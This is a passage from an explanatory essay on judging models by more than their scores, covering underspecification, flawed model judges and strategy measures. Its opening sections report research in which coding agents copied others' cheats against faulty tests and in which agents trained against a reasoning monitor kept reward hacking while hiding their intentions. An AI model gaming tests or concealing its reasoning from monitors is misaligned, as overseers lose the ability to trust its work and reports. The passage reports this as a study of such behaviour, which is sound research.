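The habit also carried over to new problems, though not always. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. The cheating rate was 70% among those who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, and 32% among those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Vaid also planted a cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. On the second problem in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

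Warnings from honest teammates worked best before a cheat in the record was labeled as accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, but 82% did if it was labeled as accepted.

Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues (2026) found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Vaid's results show that a model's strategy can change greatly depending on what its teammates have done, which testing one agent at a time would miss. They don't show how often cheating starts in ordinary use, because all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

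Developers can also use a second model to look for cheating in an agent's written reasoning, but this works less well if they train the agent to avoid being caught. As Vaid recounts, Baker and colleagues (2025) found that a monitor could detect reward hacking from the reasoning in programming tasks. When they added the monitor's verdict to the training reward and trained the agents extensively, the agents kept cheating but stopped revealing their intentions. The code and the log of actions are still useful then, because an agent can leave a plan out of its reasoning more easily than it can remove a cheat from the code it submits.

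### Who reads the logs?

Expert readers are expensive, and Yeadon and colleagues could afford to have physicists check only 174 of their 237 solutions. Even school-level work takes time to check. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) paid 195 people $10 each to solve 3 mathematics problems and mark 9 solutions, which typically took 38 minutes, or about 3 minutes per item. At that speed, one person would need about 1,000 hours to check the work of Vaid's 20,111 agents.

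Vaid therefore used a program to flag suspicious code, and had language models read every flagged submission and a random 10% of the others. The random sample could reveal cheats that the program had missed. The models weren't told which experimental condition a submission came from, so the expected result couldn't bias their judgments. In the first experiment, they confirmed only 78% of the flags. Vaid then revised the program, and in the next six experiments they confirmed at least 99%.

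Recognising code that names the test inputs is fairly easy, but judging an argument is harder, and model judges tend to be too generous when the final answer is right. Sun and colleagues gave nine models solutions with right answers but obvious flaws, such as a missing step, steps in the wrong order or circular reasoning. The models could solve at least 94% of the original problems themselves. But GPT-5 noticed that something was wrong in only 52% of the flawed solutions, and the best judge, Claude Fable 5, did so in 83%.

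One of these solutions claimed that a boy had 20 toy trucks because of a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation the student hadn't written. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes a similar mistake with real students' work. Gemini gave 14 out of 14 to a solution that had the right area but skipped required steps.

People noticed the flaws 75% of the time, only 6 points below their success rate at solving the problems. They were better judges than most of the models, but Sun and colleagues gave them only the easier problems. People did little better than chance when the flaw was a missing step, which was also difficult for the models.

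Yeadon and colleagues tested whether eight models judged physics solutions better when given the right answer. They asked the models to flag any solution that contained an error. With the right answer, the models' *balanced accuracy* (the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed) rose from 0.64 to 0.80. But nearly all the extra flawed solutions they caught had a wrong final answer. On the 24 solutions with a right final answer and a false step, the models did no better with the answer than without it, and possibly worse.

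A program that compared only the final answers would have had a balanced accuracy of 0.89. It would have flagged all 83 solutions with wrong answers and passed all 130 sound ones, but missed all 24 flawed solutions with correct answers. Claude Fable 5, the best judge that wasn't given the answer, scored 0.84. A judge's high score therefore doesn't show that it checked the reasoning.

Yeadon and colleagues then took solutions with wrong answers and told the judges that those answers were correct. Fable 5 had flagged 83% of these solutions without a reference answer but now flagged only 19%. When they gave the judges a false reference answer for a sound solution, the flag rate rose by 58 percentage points on average. In 83% of the new flags, the judge cited a step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong instead of just reporting that the answers disagreed.

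This could easily happen by accident. Yeadon and colleagues considered the reference answer wrong or physically flawed for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely. A judge with a bad answer key may accept false reasoning that leads to the listed answer and find imaginary errors in reasoning that doesn't.

Detailed grading instructions don't always help either. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a proof that a human grader gave 1 point. GPT-5 Mini graded it 16 times with minimal information and gave it 2.9 points on average. With a full grading template, it gave the proof the maximum of 7 points every time.

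Researchers therefore compare judges with people as well as with themselves, and the level of agreement depends on the question. In a pilot for the physics study, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They chose the same first incorrect step only 43% of the time. Some of this disagreement came from deciding whether a false start counts as an error, so the annotators needed a clearer rule as well as more knowledge of physics.

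## When does it matter how a model reaches correct answers?

Finding out how a model reaches its answers takes extra experiments and sometimes access to its internals. For some uses the effort isn't worthwhile, because correct answers reached by an odd method are just as useful. But a high score is misleading for other uses unless people also know how the model achieved it.

### When a score or a check is enough

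Suppose a company wants a model to sort its incoming letters by department. Staff label 10,000 letters chosen at random, and the model sorts 95% of them correctly. If future letters come from the same source in the same mix, the model will sort about 95% of those correctly too, give or take half a percentage point. This follows from random sampling alone, so it holds whether the model uses the whole letter or only a few telltale words. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes such a test as a contract about average performance on future data of the same kind. Studying the model's strategy would be a less direct way to estimate the same average.

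Checking each answer is better still. If a model factors 8,633 into 89 × 97, anyone can check the result by multiplying, whether the model calculated the factors or guessed them. Similarly, a proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms and earlier results, so the proved statement is true however the model found the proof. Someone still has to confirm that the statement in the checker is the one they wanted to prove, but this requires no knowledge of the model.

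Even low accuracy may not matter when answers can be checked completely, because it only increases the number of attempts needed. If a model finds a valid proof in 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one in 100 attempts.

Both arguments depend on conditions that often don't hold. Clever Hans would have kept his high score as long as his questioners knew the answers, but people usually ask a question because they don't know the answer. A check covers only what it tests, so agents in Vaid's experiments could pass faulty tests by writing code to fit them.

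### One hundred copies of one model

Two older studies are still the standard demonstrations of what a score does not show. In the first, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a small language model Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies began with the same BERT weights and learned from the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small final layer.

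On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Two copies gave the same answer 93% of the time on average, so comparing their mistakes on that test would have done little to predict the later results.

McCoy and colleagues then used sentences designed to expose the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%. Guessing would score 50%, so most copies relied heavily on the shortcut, and even the best hadn't mastered the distinction.

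How much this matters depends on how often swapped pairs turn up. Take two copies of a model that both score 84% on ordinary sentences but score 0% and 66% on swapped pairs. If swapped pairs make up 1% of the work, the copies' overall scores are about 83% and 84%. If they make up 20%, the scores are about 67% and 80%.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can arrive at many solutions that fit the training data equally well, so small accidents determine which one a copy reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, a 2023 follow-up, supports this by describing a finding that the better copies and the shortcut copies occupy separate regions of low error. Within each group, researchers could move gradually from one copy's weights to another's without losing much accuracy, but they could not do so between groups.

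Some failures occurred in every copy. When the first sentence was passive, as in sentences like "The senators were helped by the managers", no copy was right more than 4% of the time about whether the senators had helped the managers. Retraining would have been a good way to find a copy that did better on swapped sentences, but it would have been useless for passive ones.

### Underspecification

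D'Amour and colleagues call a training process *underspecified* if it could produce many different models whose average error is close to the lowest possible on new examples from the same source as the training data. The standard test uses such examples, so it can't distinguish between these models, although they may behave very differently on examples from other sources.

Underspecification differs from the more familiar case in which a shortcut improves accuracy on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped to predict the diagnosis in the training pictures, so any model that made full use of the data would have used them. With underspecification, a model that avoids the shortcut can score just as well, but nothing in the training process favours it.

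To look for underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50 that differed only in their random starting point. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's score on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones. The standard deviation was only 0.3 points on brightened versions, so training had left some abilities more to chance than others.

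The same thing happened with a network meant to detect diabetic eye disease in clinics from pictures of the retina. Ten copies of the network varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from their training than on the standard test. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities of disease for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the fifth. The results for skin conditions are weaker, because although accuracy varied between copies for some skin types, the small number of pictures could plausibly explain the variation for all but one type.

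This evidence shows that two models can pass the same test using strategies that later lead to different answers, even when their developers did nothing differently. But these networks are now old and were copies of the same design, so we can't infer from them how much today's leading models differ.

### Does measured strategy predict later failures?

A strategy measure worth using should predict failures that accuracy doesn't. Researchers have tested this directly since 2025, with encouraging results on simple tasks and mixed results on others.

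In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. A model could accept a string because it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or because every bracket closes properly. The training strings satisfied both rules or neither, and every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of that kind. The string "())(" satisfies only the first rule, since it has two brackets of each kind but they don't match up.

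On strings like this, most models followed one rule or the other. A few followed neither, and their answers depended only on the first bracket, a strategy that could not have produced their high scores on the familiar strings. Accuracy did not help predict which rule a model would follow, because all the scores were nearly perfect, but the models' attention did. In some models, part of the attention mechanism tracked the points where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, and these models usually followed the proper nesting rule on the new strings. Li and colleagues could see this attention pattern using only the familiar strings.

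The pattern could predict a behaviour without causing it. When Li and colleagues disrupted the attention, models with one version of the pattern got worse at applying the nesting rule, while models with another version got better. Either version could still help someone choose among the 270 models.

Causal information seems to help more for predicting whether one model's individual answers are right. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used tasks such as judging whether an item's price falls within a range. They found the internal activity that carried the key intermediate result when the model answered correctly. They then changed the prompts, for instance by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, and checked whether the model was still computing that result.

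Methods that used a model's causal mechanism predicted correct answers better than the model's confidence or internal features chosen without a causal test. Each method was scored on how likely it was to rank a random correct answer above a random wrong one, and the best causal method improved that score by about 14% on average. The comparison didn't include accuracy, since a single average can't show which answers are wrong. To use the causal methods, researchers must already know the mechanism, which they rarely do for everyday tasks.

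Image networks provide a more practical test. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) studied networks that come in two published versions. The newer version scores higher on ImageNet photographs. They wanted to predict which version would do better on nine new sets of pictures, of subjects such as flowers and aircraft, with a simple classifier trained on top.

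Inside a network, each picture becomes a point, and pictures of the same kind form a cloud. Chou and colleagues measured how many useful directions each cloud spreads in and whether the network had squeezed it too much. They interpret excessive squeezing as a sign that the network relies on a narrow set of features. This describes the network's strategy less specifically than naming a rule would, but the squeezing can be measured on ordinary pictures.

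Choosing the version with the less squeezed clouds picked the one that transferred better in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Chou and colleagues report 37% for choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy. Most of this advantage comes from the newer versions often transferring worse, since the cloud measures favoured the older version for all but one of the networks in those comparisons. Always choosing the older version would have been right in 85 of the 126 (67%), although nobody would have known to do that in advance.

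In another of Chou and colleagues' experiments, the new pictures were noisy or otherwise damaged versions of familiar ones, and the ordinary test score was the best predictor. This needn't conflict with D'Amour and colleagues' result, because a large difference in accuracy can be informative even when a tiny one isn't. Chou and colleagues' networks ranged from 88% to 95%, while D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies had almost identical scores.

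Testing a model on another dataset is easier than any of these methods, but it may not expose a shortcut. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues compared datasets that researchers use to test question-answering models under new conditions. Some revealed known shortcuts less well than an ordinary test did, partly because the same shortcuts worked on the new data. Programs that estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data have a similar weakness. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that they failed when misleading features were strongly linked to the right answers, which is when a warning would be most useful.

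The evidence supports measuring strategy when accuracies are equal and the expected change is specific, but not replacing accuracy with a general strategy score. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still calls detecting failures of generalisation a significant challenge for interpretability.

### Should models work the way people do?

A model can have a general, reliable strategy that no person would use. The philosopher Buckner argues in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences* that critics often underrate machines by comparing them with an inflated picture of human thought, a bias he calls *anthropofabulation*. He was writing about the image and game-playing networks of the 2010s, but the complaints he answers are still common.

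Some critics say that neural networks need millions of examples, while a child can learn about a toy from one. Buckner replies that ten minutes with a toy amounts to 6,000 or more views, because human vision can separate 10 to 12 images a second. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, so he puts the fair count in the tens of thousands. This narrows the gap but doesn't always close it. By Buckner's figures, the Go program AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself, while Lee Sedol, the champion it beat, could not have played more than 50,000.

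Critics also complain that networks can't explain their decisions. Buckner points to evidence that people often explain their own actions by inferring the causes afterwards, without special access to them. If so, Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it added 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method resembles explanations people give. The resemblance doesn't make the claim accurate, but it does make the claim a poor reason to rank the model below people.

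Unequal testing conditions can also inflate people's scores relative to models'. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models at matching subjects with verbs in deeply nested sentences. Only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Millière and Rathkopf call it *mechanistic chauvinism* to dismiss a method because people don't use it. One objection is that the human way is the natural standard, because humans are the only undisputed case of thinking with language and models learned from human text. Millière and Rathkopf accept the human way as a place to start looking but not as a condition of competence, because the investigation may turn up abilities that have no human equivalent. A different method can be better, as when Llama-4 Maverick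 beat the supposedly optimal linear mix of text and image. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, also question whether researchers should test language models on benchmarks made for people.

The shortcut in the BERT copies was still a bad strategy because it failed on simple sentences, and it would have been just as bad if people used it.

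There is a case for models sharing human concepts even if those concepts aren't superior, because people use them to instruct a model and to guess where it will fail. Someone who has watched a model handle several puzzles about objects inside other objects will expect it to handle the next one. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) studied this kind of inference by asking people how a model's answer to one question changed what they expected on another. If the model groups problems differently than people do, those expectations can be wrong even when its average score is high.

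For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) made 1,600 new grid puzzles for the 16 ConceptARC concepts. An independent person could name the intended concept for 97% of them. Inside the models, however, the puzzles clustered mainly by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring, removing or moving them, rather than by concept. Two puzzles that involved moving objects were often close together even if only one was about "inside and outside". Without a causal test, it isn't clear that this clustering determines the models' answers.

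The best model produced the right grid 63% of the time, but every model got all ten test grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A user who saw a model get one grid right would therefore often be wrong to expect it to get all ten. Some of these failures may come from slips rather than wrong rules, since a model that applied the right rule to every puzzle but made a mistake in one grid in twenty would still miss at least one grid on 40% of the puzzles.

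Comparing a model's strategy with a human's is a reasonable way to test whether people can predict and direct the model, but the wrong way to test whether it can do a task in general. Even for prediction and direction, the model does not have to think like a person throughout, as long as it can reliably use and report the concepts that the work requires.

### When people want more than the answer

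Mathematics is a hard case for the view that checked answers are enough. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that 25 Fields Medal winners published a joint statement in September 2026, a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems. In the statement, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can now solve major problems but object that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

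The medallists argue that, in the past, a mathematician who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new ideas, which others then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. A solution was a good sign of understanding because there was hardly any other way to get one. If companies produce solutions quickly to show what their models can do, the solutions may come without this work, and a solution will no longer be a good sign of understanding. The same problem arises with any score that people once had good reason to trust.

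Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but expects the objection to seem weaker over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that ideas of understanding and valid proof have changed before. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, ran to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician could fully absorb. He thinks groups of mathematicians can interpret AI's proofs as they have interpreted difficult human ones.

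Both sides accept that the proofs are correct but disagree about whether people will interpret them, which a proof checker can't settle. The method that matters here is in the proof, and readers can study it without knowing how the network found the proof. How much mathematicians can learn depends on how clear the proof is, rather than on how well anyone understands the network.

### Choosing what to measure

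Accuracy is enough when future inputs will come from the same source as the test inputs and in the same mix, only the average result matters, and someone keeps testing fresh samples in case the mix changes. Checking each answer is enough when the check covers everything the user needs, the model can't tamper with it, and a failed attempt has only minor consequences. The cases below require another measurement in addition to the overall score.

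| Condition of use | What to measure as well |
|---|---|
| Inputs will change, for example with a new camera or new customers | Accuracy on diagnostic items built around the expected change |
| Several candidate models have nearly equal scores | Each candidate's results on those same items, before choosing one |
| Errors on a rare case or a small group are costly | Accuracy on that case or group alone |
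| The model can see or exploit the check | The code it submits and the log of its actions |
| People must direct the model or predict its failures | The rule it states, and whether it follows that rule on new items |
| The model judges other models | How many mistakes it shares with them |
| People want to learn from the result | Whether they can follow and reuse the proof or explanation |
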